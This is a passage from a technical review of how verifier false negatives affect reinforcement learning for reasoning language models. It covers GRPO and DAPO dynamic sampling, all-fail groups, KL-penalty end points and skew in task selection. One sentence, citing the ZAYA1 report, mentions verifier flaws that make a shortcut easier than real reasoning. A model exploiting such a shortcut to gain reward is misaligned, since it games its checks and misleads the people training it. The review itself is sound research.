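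Clipping, which limits the size of each change, matters less. Rad and colleagues show that it does not affect the average path to leading order, as long as the steps are small compared with the limits.

### With a KL penalty, the end point depends on J

When a KL penalty pulls the model back towards its reference copy, usually the model before training, random errors change the final success rate as well as the speed of learning. The success rate settles where the reward's push and the penalty's pull balance, and the errors move that point by weakening the push.

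El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for an idealised version of GRPO that fully solves the penalised problem at every iteration. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their end point satisfies

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(s₀/(1 − s₀)) + J/(βσ),

where s₀ is the reference model's success rate, β is the weight of the penalty, and σ takes its value at the end point. With J between 0 and 1, the solution lies above s₀ and strictly below the one for clean rewards. More training does not close the gap. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a penalty to their own equation, and they set β to zero in their experiments to isolate the effect of the reward.

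The final success rate with false negatives is strictly below the rate with clean rewards, but the difference can be negligible. Suppose the reference model solves 20% of attempts at a prompt and δ is 50%. With β at 1, El Mansouri and colleagues' equation gives a final success rate of 68% with clean rewards and 45% with false negatives. With β at 0.1, both rates are above 99.9%. Real runs take small gradient steps and share one set of parameters among many prompts, so these figures illustrate how much the result depends on β and do not predict any run's accuracy.

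### When rejections are not independent

With mean-centred advantages, the average update is 1 − δ times the clean one even if the verifier's errors within a group are not independent. For example, if a grading server times out at random and fails whole groups at once, the factor is still 1 − δ, but the update has more variance. In that case, GRPO's factor also becomes 1 − δ at every success rate, because each group either keeps its clean advantages or loses them all.

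An average factor can be misleading when the verifier rejects every answer to some prompts, because the model gets no useful signal from those prompts but learns from the others at full speed.

If rejection depends on how the model writes its answer, even the direction changes. The mean-centred update follows the gradient of the observed pass rate q = s(1 − δ), where δ is now an average over the correct answers the model tends to give. By the product rule,

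∇q = (1 − δ)∇s − s∇δ.

The first term is the familiar shortened gradient. The second pushes the model to write its correct answers in ways that the verifier accepts. The second term was absent before because random rejection makes ∇δ zero. It matters more as s approaches 1 and there is less left to gain from the first term. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this sort violate their assumptions, and treat their error rates as averages that leave some bias uncorrected.

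### TinyV's learnability theorem

Xu and colleagues give a different argument that false negatives slow training. They define "learnability" at step k as the KL divergence between the model before and after the step. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a higher value means the step changed the model more. Their theorem is that learnability is higher at every step with accurate rewards than with false negatives.

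The proof assumes that the pass rate in the run with accurate rewards rises at every step, always less than doubles, and stays above the pass rate in the noisy run. It starts from an idealised recursion for GRPO with a KL penalty, which Youssef Mroueh derived in 2025. The proof expresses the size of a step as a function of the pass rates before and after it, then lowers both pass rates from their values in the accurate run to those in the noisy run.

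Shifting both runs by the same amount works only if the gap between them is the same before and after the step. Xu and colleagues do not state this condition, and it generally does not hold. Random rejection alone creates a gap of δs between true and observed success for the same model, and the theorem assumes that s rises, which widens the gap. The proof also needs the noisy run's pass rate to increase by less than a factor of two at each step, but the stated assumption covers only the accurate run. Finally, the proof uses the same reference-model pass rate for both verifiers, although a verifier with false negatives would pass fewer of that model's answers.

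A version without these gaps might hold for part of training, but it is unlikely to hold for every step. In Rad and colleagues' model, which has no KL penalty, the clean run eventually takes smaller steps than the noisy one because it has less left to learn.

KL divergence measures how far the model moved but not in which direction, so a larger step is not necessarily a better one. In the group of eight correct answers, accurate rewards leave the model unchanged, while a single false negative moves it. The noisy verifier therefore has the higher "learnability" on that prompt, even though it doesn't make correct answers more likely overall. The accuracy curves from Xu and colleagues' training runs are better evidence than the theorem of how much false negatives harm training.

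## Groups in which every answer fails, and the rollouts thrown away

When every rollout for a prompt fails, the group produces no gradient, and the compute used to generate it is wasted. False negatives create more of these groups, because the verifier can reject the only correct answers the model found.

Generating rollouts takes up a large part of training time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which it took from about 70% to over 90% of a training step, in systems where the update waits for the last rollout to finish. In their own smaller test, it took 49%, or 58% with longer chains of reasoning.

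### How often every rollout fails

If the verifier passes each rollout independently with probability q, all G rollouts fail with probability (1 − q)^G. Suppose a model solves a prompt 10% of the time and writes eight rollouts. With a perfect verifier, q is 0.1 and the probability that all eight fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the verifier randomly rejects correct answers at a rate δ of 50%, q falls to 0.05 and the probability rises to 0.95⁸, or 66%. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so the extra 23% of groups contain at least one correct answer that the verifier rejected.

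The table gives the same calculation for other prompts, again with groups of eight. The figure in brackets is the share of all-fail groups that contain a correct answer.

| True success rate | Perfect verifier | δ = 10% | δ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 47% (8%) | 66% (35%) |
| 30% | 6% | 8% (29%) | 27% (79%) |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% (53%) | 10% (96%) |

On very hard prompts, most all-fail groups contain no correct answers, even when δ is high. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, groups with no correct answers are so rare that an all-fail group more likely contains a correct answer that the verifier rejected, even at a δ of 10%.

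When q is small, (1 − q)^G is close to e^(−qG). Since q is s(1 − δ), random rejection has nearly the same effect on the all-fail share as shrinking the group from G rollouts to G(1 − δ). At a success rate of 10%, a group of eight with a δ of 50% is about as likely to fail entirely as a group of four with a perfect verifier (66% in both cases). Larger groups can therefore make up for random rejection. At the same success rate, bringing the all-fail probability down to 5% takes 29 rollouts with a perfect verifier and 59 with a δ of 50%.

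Extra rollouts don't help with whole-prompt rejection, because q is 0 and every answer in the group fails regardless of the model's success rate.

The two patterns also differ when training visits the same prompt repeatedly. Suppose training passes over the data 12 times and the success rate stays at 10%. With random rejection at a δ of 50%, the chance that the prompt yields an all-fail group on all 12 visits is 0.7%, so the noise usually only delays the first useful group. Under whole-prompt rejection the chance is 100%, which effectively removes the prompt from training.

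The pattern of false negatives matters most on prompts of medium difficulty. If δ averages 50% because the verifier rejects every correct answer on half the prompts and none on the rest, then at a success rate of 10%, every answer fails in 72% of groups, compared with 66% when the verifier rejects correct answers at random. At a success rate of 50%, every answer fails in 50% of groups, compared with 10% under random rejection.

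Real datasets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 Big-Math problems, each attempted 64 times by Llama-3.1-8B, and calculated how many would produce zero-advantage groups (all-pass or all-fail). The share was 44% with groups of 8 and still 17% with groups of 64. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, and Bay and Yearick call this combined 11.2% irreducible. That is true of the logged attempts, but a problem with no passes in 64 attempts may just be very hard, with a success rate of 1% or so, or it may have a faulty reference answer. Pass counts alone can't distinguish the two, and more sampling would eventually help only with the hard problem.

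### All-fail groups while Qwen2.5-7B trained

Xu and colleagues measured how many all-fail groups in a training run actually contained a correct answer that the checker had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, with GRPO for 12 passes through 5,000 hard Big-Math questions. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt. Prime Verifier, the rule-based checker from their dataset study, set the rewards. The two judging models from that study re-graded the rollouts, but their grades did not affect the training.

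Early in the run, Prime Verifier rejected every rollout for about 50% of prompts, while the judging models did so for only about 35%. So about three in ten of Prime Verifier's all-fail groups contained a correct answer.

These falsely failed groups can't contain all the false negatives, which averaged about 20% of rollouts over the run. They made up 15% of groups, so they held at most 15% of rollouts, even if every answer in them was correct. If the two figures applied at the same point in training, at least a quarter of the false negatives were in groups where another answer passed, and these received negative advantages instead of zero.

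Choosing hard questions probably inflates these figures, but one selection rule would lower them. Xu and colleagues kept questions that a DeepSeek-distilled model passed exactly 25% of the time, so at least one of its answers to each had passed. That rule would exclude most questions with a broken reference answer. The 15-point gap is therefore mainly evidence about partial rejection, such as rejection of certain formats, and could be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions.

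Xu and colleagues summarise the loss with "prompt efficiency", the share of prompts in a batch with at least one pass and at least one failure. It was higher under the judging models' verdicts than under the checker's throughout training, but the gap narrowed in the later stages.

The gap can narrow even if the checker's false-negative rate stays the same. With a constant δ of 50% and groups of eight, false negatives add 26 percentage points to the share of groups in which every answer fails when the success rate is 20%, but only 10 points at 50% and less than 1 point at 90%. As the model improves, a group is more likely to contain several correct answers, and at least one of them usually passes. On prompts the model has mastered, false negatives raise measured prompt efficiency, because a group of eight correct answers with one rejection counts as efficient even though it contains no wrong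 answers to learn from.

By the end of training, 46.7% of prompts had received at least one false negative. Xu and colleagues suggest that this share grew because the model explored answer formats that the checker doesn't recognise. But the share is cumulative, so it would grow even if the error rate stayed constant.

### The correlation with test scores

A high all-fail share, meaning the share of problems on which every rollout fails, often accompanies poor performance. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker variant of GRPO at a series of training checkpoints. For each variant, they recorded the all-fail share and a relative score, which was the variant's test score divided by the better of the two variants' scores at that checkpoint. The correlation between the all-fail share and the relative score was −0.86.

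This does not show that all-fail groups caused the lower scores. A variant that is better for any reason solves more training problems, which reduces its all-fail share, and also solves more test problems. Dividing by the better score removes the progress common to both variants, but not this shared cause. Successive checkpoints of one run also resemble each other, so the reported p-value of less than 0.001 probably overstates the evidence if it was calculated in the usual way, which treats them as independent. The correlation also covers all failures that the verifier recorded, both real and false.

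An experiment that lowers the all-fail share would be better evidence. The same paper proposes Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization (AERO), which gives extra rollouts to prompts where all the early ones failed. AERO cut the average all-fail share from 33.6% to 26.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 24.4% to 17.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model. Average test accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points with the smaller model (p = 0.28) and 1.1 points with the larger (p = 0.05). AERO also changes which rollouts the model trains on, so these gains may not come from having fewer all-fail groups. Their small size still suggests that the effect of all-fail groups is much weaker than a correlation of −0.86 might imply.

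### Dynamic sampling

The best-known response to zero-advantage groups is the filter in *DAPO*, called dynamic sampling. The training program repeats the following steps for each update.

1. It draws a batch of prompts and generates G rollouts for each with the current model.
2. The verifier scores the rollouts.
3. The program discards every group whose rollouts all passed or all failed, and puts the remaining groups in a buffer.
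4. If the buffer holds too few groups to fill a training batch, the program draws more prompts and returns to the first step.
5. Once the buffer is full, the program computes the advantages and updates the model.

The DAPO team said it was mainly worried about prompts whose rollouts were all correct. These became more common as training progressed, which left fewer useful groups in each batch and made the gradient noisier. But the filter also discards all-fail groups.

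The team reported that dynamic sampling raised the score of its 32-billion-parameter model from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The team added dynamic sampling after several other changes, so the eight-point gain measures its effect on top of theirs. The gain is equivalent to solving between two and three more problems per attempt at the set, averaged over 32 attempts.

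The team also said that dynamic sampling had little effect on total training time. Dynamic sampling generates more rollouts per update, but the model needed fewer updates to reach the same score. Generating the extra rollouts in parallel also adds little delay when the whole system has to wait for the longest responses anyway. A later comparison in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. DAPO generated three times as many rollouts per update as GRPO, but generation took only about twice as long (500 seconds instead of 250).

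We can learn little from DAPO's results about how much the filter wastes when false negatives are common, because DAPO prepared its data to avoid them. It used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer, which a rule-based checker rarely misjudges. One problem had the answer 11 − 2√6. In the rewritten version, the answer is written as k − m√n and the task is to find k + m + n, which is 19.

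### The price of a usable group

With dynamic sampling, the average number of rollouts generated for each group that survives the filter is

G / (1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G).

For the prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, sampled in groups of eight, 57% of groups survive with a perfect verifier, so each surviving group takes 14 rollouts on average. If the verifier randomly rejects half of correct answers (a δ of 50%), only 34% of groups survive, and each takes 24 rollouts. If it instead rejects all correct answers on half of such prompts and none on the rest, each surviving group takes 28.

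These figures assume that all the prompts in the pool are equally hard. Xu and colleagues trained without a filter, but their measurements allow a rough estimate for a real mixture. Ignoring all-pass groups, a filter needs 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 groups for each one it keeps if 50% are all-fail, and 1.54 if 35% are. By raising the all-fail share from 35% to 50%, the checker's mistakes would have increased the number of rollouts needed early in training by about 30%.

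On easy prompts, false negatives reduce the number of rollouts that dynamic sampling needs. If the model solves a prompt 90% of the time and the verifier is perfect, the filter discards 43% of groups because every rollout passes, and each kept group takes 14 rollouts on average. With a δ of 10%, it takes fewer than 10. But 30% of the kept groups then consist entirely of correct answers, and the filter keeps them only because the verifier rejected at least one of those answers. A low number of rollouts per kept group therefore doesn't mean that training is efficient.

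A different formula sometimes appears as the cost of DAPO. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, calculate the expected number of rollouts when a program keeps sampling one prompt until it has at least one pass and one failure. The first rollout passes with probability q, after which the program waits 1/(1 − q) rollouts on average for a failure. Otherwise it waits 1/q for a pass. The total is

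q(1 + 1/(1 − q)) + (1 − q)(1 + 1/q) = 1/(q(1 − q)) − 1.

This gives 10.1 rollouts when q is 0.1 and 20.1 when q is 0.05. Xu and Ding attribute the procedure to DAPO, but DAPO's published algorithm keeps the group size fixed and replaces a discarded group with groups from other prompts. The difference matters most under whole-prompt rejection, where DAPO wastes one group each time it draws the faulty prompt, but a program that keeps resampling the prompt never stops unless it has a limit.

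### Real failures and false ones

In the example, each usable group requires 24 rollouts, 8 in the group that the filter keeps and about 16 in groups that it discards. Of those 16, about 10 are in groups with no correct answer, and between 5 and 6 are in groups where the verifier rejected every correct answer.

False negatives account for more than the last 5 or 6 rollouts. With a perfect verifier, the program would need 14 rollouts, so false negatives add almost 10. The rest of the increase comes from real failures, because when the verifier spoils groups that would have been usable, the program has to sample more groups in total and gets more genuine all-fail groups.

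The filter cannot distinguish a group of wrong answers from a group containing correct answers that the checker rejected, because it receives eight zeros in both cases. Distinguishing them requires other evidence of correctness, such as a second check on the rejected answers. Without it, a high discard rate could mean that the problems are too hard for the model, that the checker is too strict, or both. These problems need different remedies, since switching to easier problems would not correct an over-strict checker's errors.

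### Learning from groups that failed

Discarding an all-fail group at least avoids penalizing any correct answers in it. Several methods instead try to learn from such groups, usually by giving the failed rollouts negative advantages. If the verifier wrongly rejected some of those rollouts, the negative advantages penalize correct answers.

The average effect of such a penalty depends on the pattern of rejection. Over all the model's responses, ∇ log π averages to zero. Over the failed ones, it averages

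E[∇ log π | fail] = −∇q/(1 − q),

so lowering the probability of failed responses moves the model, on average, towards a higher observed pass rate. With random rejection, this also raises the true success rate. In the running example with a δ of 50%, correct answers make up 10% of all responses but only 5% of failures, and the penalty falls disproportionately on wrong answers. If the verifier rejects everything on a prompt, failures are an ordinary sample of the model's responses, ∇q is zero, and the penalties average out to nothing except noise. If the verifier rejects a particular format, the penalties push the model away from that format.

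**More attempts.** AERO delays penalising an all-fail group by generating more rollouts. It starts with eight per prompt and, if all fail, adds two at a time until one passes or a shared budget runs out. This helps when the verifier rejects correct answers at random, but less than it would with a perfect verifier. In the example, eight further rollouts include a pass 34% of the time instead of 57%. When a rollout passes, AERO trains on it and one failed rollout, which has a 5% chance of being correct. If a prompt's test is broken, no rollout passes, and the extra attempts use up budget that other prompts could have used.

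**Past correct answers.** AR3PO, a method from Zhang, Yao and colleagues, stores answers that passed at earlier steps. If every current rollout for a prompt fails, it replaces one of them with a stored answer to the same prompt and recomputes the advantages. In a group of eight, the stored answer then has an advantage of +2.65 and the seven current failures have −0.38 each. One version trains on all eight, while the other uses the stored answer only to calculate the advantages and trains on the seven failures.

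The two versions treat false failures differently. Suppose three of the seven failures are actually correct. The advantages of the correct answers sum to 2.65 − 3 × 0.38 = +1.51 when the model trains on all eight answers, but to −1.13 when it trains only on the failures. If correct answers are rejected at random, the second version's update still points in the right direction on average, for the reason given above, but in a group like this one it makes every correct answer it trains on less probable.

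The version that trains only on failures nevertheless scored slightly higher in tests with Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 43.1 across four mathematics benchmarks against 42.8 for the other. DAPO averaged 42.9 while generating 4.2 times as many rollouts. Those runs used DAPO's dataset, whose answers are integers, so false negatives should be rare and the results don't show how the versions compare under a strict checker. Both versions have some protection against broken prompts, because if no answer to a prompt has ever passed, there is no stored answer to reuse and the group produces no update. If the checker accepts only one format, however, the stored answer will be in that format, and the update will favour it over correct answers written differently.

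**Solution prefixes.** Another approach gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and asks it to finish. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of this prefix during training so that about half of all rollouts pass, then withdraws it towards the end. The model receives no gradient on the prefix. With equal training compute, excluding a one-time calibration, the method's accuracy on held-out hard problems was more than double GRPO's for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.6 times GRPO's for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

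If the verifier rejects correct answers at random, a prefix makes it more likely that at least one passes, because more of the answers are correct. But the same verifier scores the completed answers, and any correct ones it rejects in a mixed group receive a negative advantage. False negatives also distort the choice of prefix length, which depends on the observed pass rate. To reach a pass rate of 50% when δ is 20%, the model has to be right 62.5% of the time, so it gets more help than intended. When δ is 50%, it has to be right every time, and all differences in reward within a group would then come from verifier errors.

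This method does worse when the verifier rejects every correct answer to a prompt. If a test rejects every correct program, no prefix can produce a pass, but the failures still lower the average pass rate, which lengthens the prefixes for all the other prompts. If the reference solution is wrong, its opening steps may lead the model to the same wrong answer, which the verifier then rewards.

**Lessons from failed attempts.** *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to predict likely pitfalls. After a failed attempt, a copy of the model is given the attempt, the reference answer and, where available, a note on the error. The copy then scores, token by token, a list of pitfalls that the model wrote without this information, and training moves the model's predictions closer to the copy's. The method doesn't need rewards to differ within a group. In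 one experiment with a 2-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed in 98% of groups, and ordinary RLVR ended with a success rate of 0.0%. Adding the method raised the rate to 60.6% with the same number of rollouts.

The added loss does not directly lower the probability of a failed answer, so a correct answer in an all-fail group avoids the usual penalty. But the method treats every failure as evidence of a pitfall. After a false negative, the copy has to find fault with a correct attempt and may point to a mistake that never happened. It may instead recognise from the reference answer that only the format differed, and the model could then learn something useful about the checker. The outcome would depend on how well the model recognises equivalent answers.

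**A baseline from outside the group.** The most direct way to get a gradient from an all-fail group is to compare its rewards with a baseline other than their own mean. For prompts that still have no pass after the extra attempts, AERO uses an estimated pass rate of (passes + 1)/(rollouts + 2) as the baseline. After eight failures the estimate is 0.1, so every failed rollout receives a negative advantage. Adding this estimate to plain GRPO raised average accuracy only from 31.8% to 32.2%. If the verifier always rejects a prompt's correct answers, the penalty applies equally to correct and incorrect answers and doesn't teach the model which to prefer. The penalty also recurs each time the prompt is sampled if the estimate is reset.

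Xu and Ding's method generates one rollout per prompt instead of a group. It subtracts a running estimate of the prompt's pass rate from the reward, then rescales the advantages across the batch. If every answer to a prompt fails, the estimate falls towards zero and so does the penalty, which limits the damage from a broken test. The penalty grows with the estimated pass rate. At 80%, a correct answer gets an advantage of −0.8 before rescaling if the test wrongly rejects it, but only +0.2 if it passes.

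## How rejected answers tilt the training mix toward easier tasks

False negatives can skew the mix of training tasks in two ways. First, when a verifier rejects correct answers, prompts the model already solves look unsolved and take up more of the training batch. The size of this effect is known only from calculation. Second, developers tend to leave out tasks whose answers are hard to check, which favours tasks with simple answers, whether or not the tasks themselves are easy. This is visible in how developers build datasets, but its effect on the trained model is uncertain.

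### Solved prompts that look mixed

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of hard prompts, which the model solves 10% of the time, and nearly solved prompts, which it solves 95% of the time. The training program samples eight rollouts per prompt and, as in dynamic sampling, keeps only the groups with at least one pass and one failure.

With a perfect verifier, 57% of the hard groups and 34% of the nearly solved groups are mixed, so hard prompts make up 63% of the kept groups. If the verifier randomly rejects 30% of correct answers, the observed pass rate falls from 10% to 7% on hard prompts and from 95% to 66.5% on nearly solved ones. Then 44% of the hard groups and 96% of the nearly solved groups are mixed, and hard prompts make up 31% of the kept groups.

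Some of that drop comes from hard groups in which every answer is now marked wrong, but most comes from nearly solved prompts, which now pass the filter almost three times as often. The same calculation with other values of δ shows that a much lower false-negative rate still produces a large shift.

| δ | Hard prompts' share of kept groups | Kept groups with no wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 0% |
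| 5% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 43% | 30% |
| 20% | 35% | 40% |
| 30% | 31% | 45% |

In a batch of 128 groups, a perfect verifier would leave about 80 hard groups and 48 nearly solved ones. With δ at 30%, there are about 40 hard groups and 88 nearly solved ones, and 57 of those 88 contain only correct answers. The filter is supposed to drop prompts the model has mastered, but it seldom does under random rejection, because even if the model always solved a prompt, 94% of its groups would appear to mix correct and incorrect answers at this δ.

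The count of groups overstates how far the learning shifts, because groups of only correct answers add nothing on average when rejection is random. Rejecting 30% of correct answers leaves 73% of the average push towards correct answers on the hard prompts and 55% on the nearly solved ones, according to the formula given earlier for groups of eight. The hard prompts' share of the total push therefore rises slightly, from 64% to 70%.

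With the noisy verifier, the batch fills after about 183 groups instead of 283, so the program samples fewer hard prompts for each update. As a result, the push from hard prompts falls by more than half per update, compared with about a quarter per rollout generated.

### When whole prompts fail

Whole-prompt rejection tilts the mix only if faulty tests or reference answers are more common at one difficulty than another. A prompt with such a fault never produces a pass, so it drops out of the batch, and the remaining prompts behave as they would with a perfect verifier. If faults affect 30% of the prompts at each difficulty, the hard share stays at 63%. If they affect 40% of the hard prompts and 10% of the nearly solved ones, the hard share would be 53%.

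Real rejections probably cluster somewhat within groups, so the hard share would fall between the 31% under random rejection and the 63% under whole-prompt rejection.

The training run by Xu and colleagues partly tests this arithmetic. Their judging models found more all-correct groups than the rule checker did, which fits the idea that false rejections make solved prompts look mixed. But the rule checker left fewer mixed groups overall, whereas the example above had more. This is because the questions were hard, and on those the checker mainly produced extra all-fail groups. Solved prompts that look mixed would matter more in an easier dataset or later in training.

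### Aiming at a pass rate

Many training programs choose prompts by difficulty before generating any rollouts, usually preferring those that the model solves about half the time. The program can only observe the pass rate q, so a target for q selects prompts with a true success rate of

s = target / (1 − δ).

If the verifier rejects 30% of correct answers (δ = 30%), tasks selected for a measured pass rate of 0.5 have a true pass rate of about 0.71. If δ varies between types of task, the same target selects a different difficulty for each type. It might select number problems that the model solves half the time alongside interval problems that it has already mastered.

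This shift may do only modest harm. For groups of eight and a δ of 30%, the average push is greatest at a true success rate of about 46%, and a prompt at 71% still receives about four-fifths of that maximum. The shift could also help a program whose target difficulty was already too high. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tested a curriculum that moved towards harder problems in stages, re-estimating their difficulty for the current model, and found that going too far reduced performance.

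A filter that keeps prompts within a range of pass rates can fail at the upper end of that range. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small text encoder to predict the model's pass rate from a question's wording. For the first 100 steps, the encoder only learns from the rewards of ordinary training. After that, the method skips prompts before generation unless their predicted pass rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. This made rollouts about 1.86 times as fast as DAPO's in the configuration the team profiled.

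The encoder learns from the verifier's average reward, so its predictions reflect the verifier's errors. If δ is 30% and the predictions are accurate, the range of 0.2 to 0.8 keeps prompts with true success rates from 29% to 100%. A prompt that the model always solves has a pass rate of 0.7 and stays in. One that it solves 25% of the time has a pass rate of 0.175 and drops out, although it would have stayed in with a perfect verifier.

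Predicting from the wording could also spread an error from one prompt to others. If the checker rejects most interval answers, the encoder may learn to predict failure on questions that ask for an interval and skip those the model has never tried. This risk is plausible but has not been measured.

Xu and Ding use a sampling weight instead of a cut-off. Each prompt's weight is √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is their running estimate of its pass rate. The first term peaks at a pass rate of 50%, and the 0.05 ensures that every prompt can still be sampled. With accurate estimates, the hard prompts above would get 57% of the draws under a perfect verifier, and the nearly solved ones would get the rest. If the verifier randomly rejected 30% of correct answers, the hard prompts' share would fall to 37%. A fully mastered prompt would then have a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.05, so the program would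 sample it about ten times as often as it should.

### Tasks removed before training

Before training, developers often have a model attempt each task several times and remove the tasks it never passes. They do this to avoid using compute on impossible problems, but a solvable task can also get no passes because its reference answer is wrong or its test is too strict. The filter can then remove a good task permanently, because no later rollout will reveal the mistake.

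Random rejection permanently removes fewer tasks when the model makes many attempts at each one. With a δ of 30%, a task that the model solves 10% of the time has a 56% chance of removal after eight attempts (43% with a perfect verifier), but only about a 1% chance after 64. More attempts don't prevent the removal of a task whose correct answers the verifier always rejects.

Zero-pass labels based on few attempts are unreliable even when the verifier makes no errors. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published method for identifying problems that a model fails to learn. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 mathematics problems in five separate runs, with eight rollouts per prompt. The method excluded 218 of 292 hard problems because they had earned no reward in at least one run. In a later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem, the model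 solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

That rule selected problems for study rather than training, but pruning problems with zero passes relies on the same kind of evidence. Chakma and colleagues also tested labels that mark a problem as hard if its estimated success rate is 10% or less. When they labeled problems twice, using 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, the two sets of hard problems had an overlap of only 0.63 to 0.73 (the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one). They estimate that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem. More rollouts reduce this sampling error, but they don't correct the error from a checker that consistently rejects correct answers.

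Xu and colleagues sampled four answers to each of the 250,000 problems in Big-Math and found that at least one was wrongly rejected for about 40,000 problems, or roughly one in six. Pass rates calculated from those verdicts would be too low for all 40,000, making the problems look harder than they are. The figure doesn't show how many of these problems would have had no passes at all, so we can't use it to tell how many pruning would remove.

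False negatives can also stop pruning from removing easy tasks. If a program removes tasks with a pass rate above 90%, a random δ of more than 10% will usually keep even fully solved tasks below that limit, given enough attempts. A stricter checker can make an easy task look hard. If a model solves a task 95% of the time but the checker rejects nine in ten of its correct answers, the pass rate is 9.5%, and a rule that selects tasks with low but non-zero pass rates would choose that task.

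These filters are used in practice. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver, describes removing prompts that are too easy or too hard before training, then filtering again during training. It reports that the second filter brought substantial further gains. But a filter applied only to the remaining prompts cannot restore a task that the first one removed by mistake. Zhao and colleagues describe a method that re-tests the training set in stages with the current model, which could give tasks lost to random rejection another chance.

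The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on training a language model, attributes most training plateaus to three causes: prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible with the available number of rollouts, and flaws in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. An over-strict checker isn't on the list, but it could be mistaken for either of the first two causes, since random rejection of correct answers keeps solved prompts in the batch and a broken test makes a solvable prompt look impossible.

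### The missing experiment

The formulas link each δ to a mix of tasks, but no published experiment seems to have tested that link directly. A direct test would inject false negatives at a known rate and record the true difficulty of the prompts in each update. Gupta and Joshi describe no such test in their survey, which covers work up to September 2026.

The closest experiments each cover only part of this question. Xu and colleagues recorded all-fail and all-correct groups during training, but the false negatives came from the checker itself, and their rate was not controlled. Egashira and colleagues controlled the errors, but their systematic false negatives depended on the format or language of the answer rather than the difficulty of the prompt.

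*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO with injected false negatives. At a δ of 10%, average accuracy across six benchmarks fell from 48.4% to 47.8%, and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The second measure depends more on problems that the model rarely solves, so it might have fallen much further than average accuracy if the noise had greatly reduced training on hard problems. Both drops were small and similar in size, but this is only weak evidence against a large effect at that rate because benchmark scores don't show which prompts filled the batches.

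### Tasks with easily checked answers

A task can be easy to check without being easy to solve. The answers to AIME competition problems are whole numbers, which a simple program can compare reliably, yet the problems are difficult. Selecting for easily checked answers therefore skews a dataset differently from selecting for solved prompts, and a dataset can have one skew without the other.

Dynamic sampling can produce this skew without a developer choosing it. Suppose a model solves two kinds of task 10% of the time, and the verifier makes no errors on one kind but randomly rejects half the correct answers on the other. With groups of eight, the easily checked kind makes up 63% of the kept groups. If the model solves both kinds 95% of the time, the skew reverses and the easily checked kind makes up only 25%, because the false rejections leave more of the other kind's groups with both accepted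 and rejected answers.

Developers favour problems with easily checked answers at every level of difficulty. Xu and colleagues say that training and evaluation sets often exclude problems whose answers are words or complicated expressions. The *DAPO* team selected problems and converted them to have integer answers, ending up with 17,000 prompts. Conversion loses less than exclusion because it keeps most of the original mathematics. But a model trained only on the converted problems gets no practice in giving an expression, an interval or a sentence as its final answer.

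Other researchers reuse the dataset, so their results also come from prompts on which false negatives should be rare. Xu and Ding trained on its English portion, and Zhao and colleagues used it as one of three training sets.

Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train two models on hard-to-check questions and, separately, on easily checked ones. The hard-to-check set had 5,000 Big-Math questions chosen because they had produced false negatives, and the other had 5,000 DeepScaleR questions, whose answers are plain numbers or simple expressions. Prime Verifier set the rewards in both cases.

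They tested the models on three existing benchmarks and on HardVerify-Math, a new set of 250 questions with answers that are hard to check. A language model graded the responses to HardVerify-Math, and Prime Verifier graded the responses to the other three benchmarks.

| Starting model | Training questions | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 58.64% | 72.40% | 44.58% | 31.65% |
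| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR | 53.01% | 72.60% | 38.55% | 32.54% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | 62.65% | 79.80% | 48.19% | 38.04% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | 55.82% | 78.00% | 56.63% | 36.11% |

Both models scored higher on HardVerify-Math after training on Big-Math than after training on DeepScaleR, by 5.6 and 6.8 percentage points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to DeepScaleR's simple answers, which they say leave a model unprepared for more complex ones. Neither dataset was consistently better on the other benchmarks. On AMC, each dataset was better for one of the models, but the percentages fit a test of only 83 questions, so the gaps are five and seven questions.

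The two training sets differed in more than answer format. Xu and colleagues chose difficult Big-Math questions, on which other models had low pass rates, but drew the DeepScaleR questions at random. Half of the test set, HardVerify-Math, also came from Big-Math. The pass-rate limits kept the same questions from appearing in both training and test, but the models trained on Big-Math had still practised on problems from that collection. Either difference could explain some or all of the gap, which is about 14 questions for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the same problems in their original and integer-answer forms would separate the effect of answer format from the effects of difficulty and source.

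## How much random rejection training tolerates

When a verifier randomly rejected 20% of correct answers, two models trained on arithmetic finished 0.3 and 4.3 percentage points below the accuracy they reached with clean rewards. At 50%, the gaps were 1.5 and 13.5 points. A third model, trained on Python problems with 70% of correct programs rejected, improved 40% as much as it did with clean rewards. All these runs stopped after a fixed number of steps, and researchers disagree about whether longer training would have closed the gaps.

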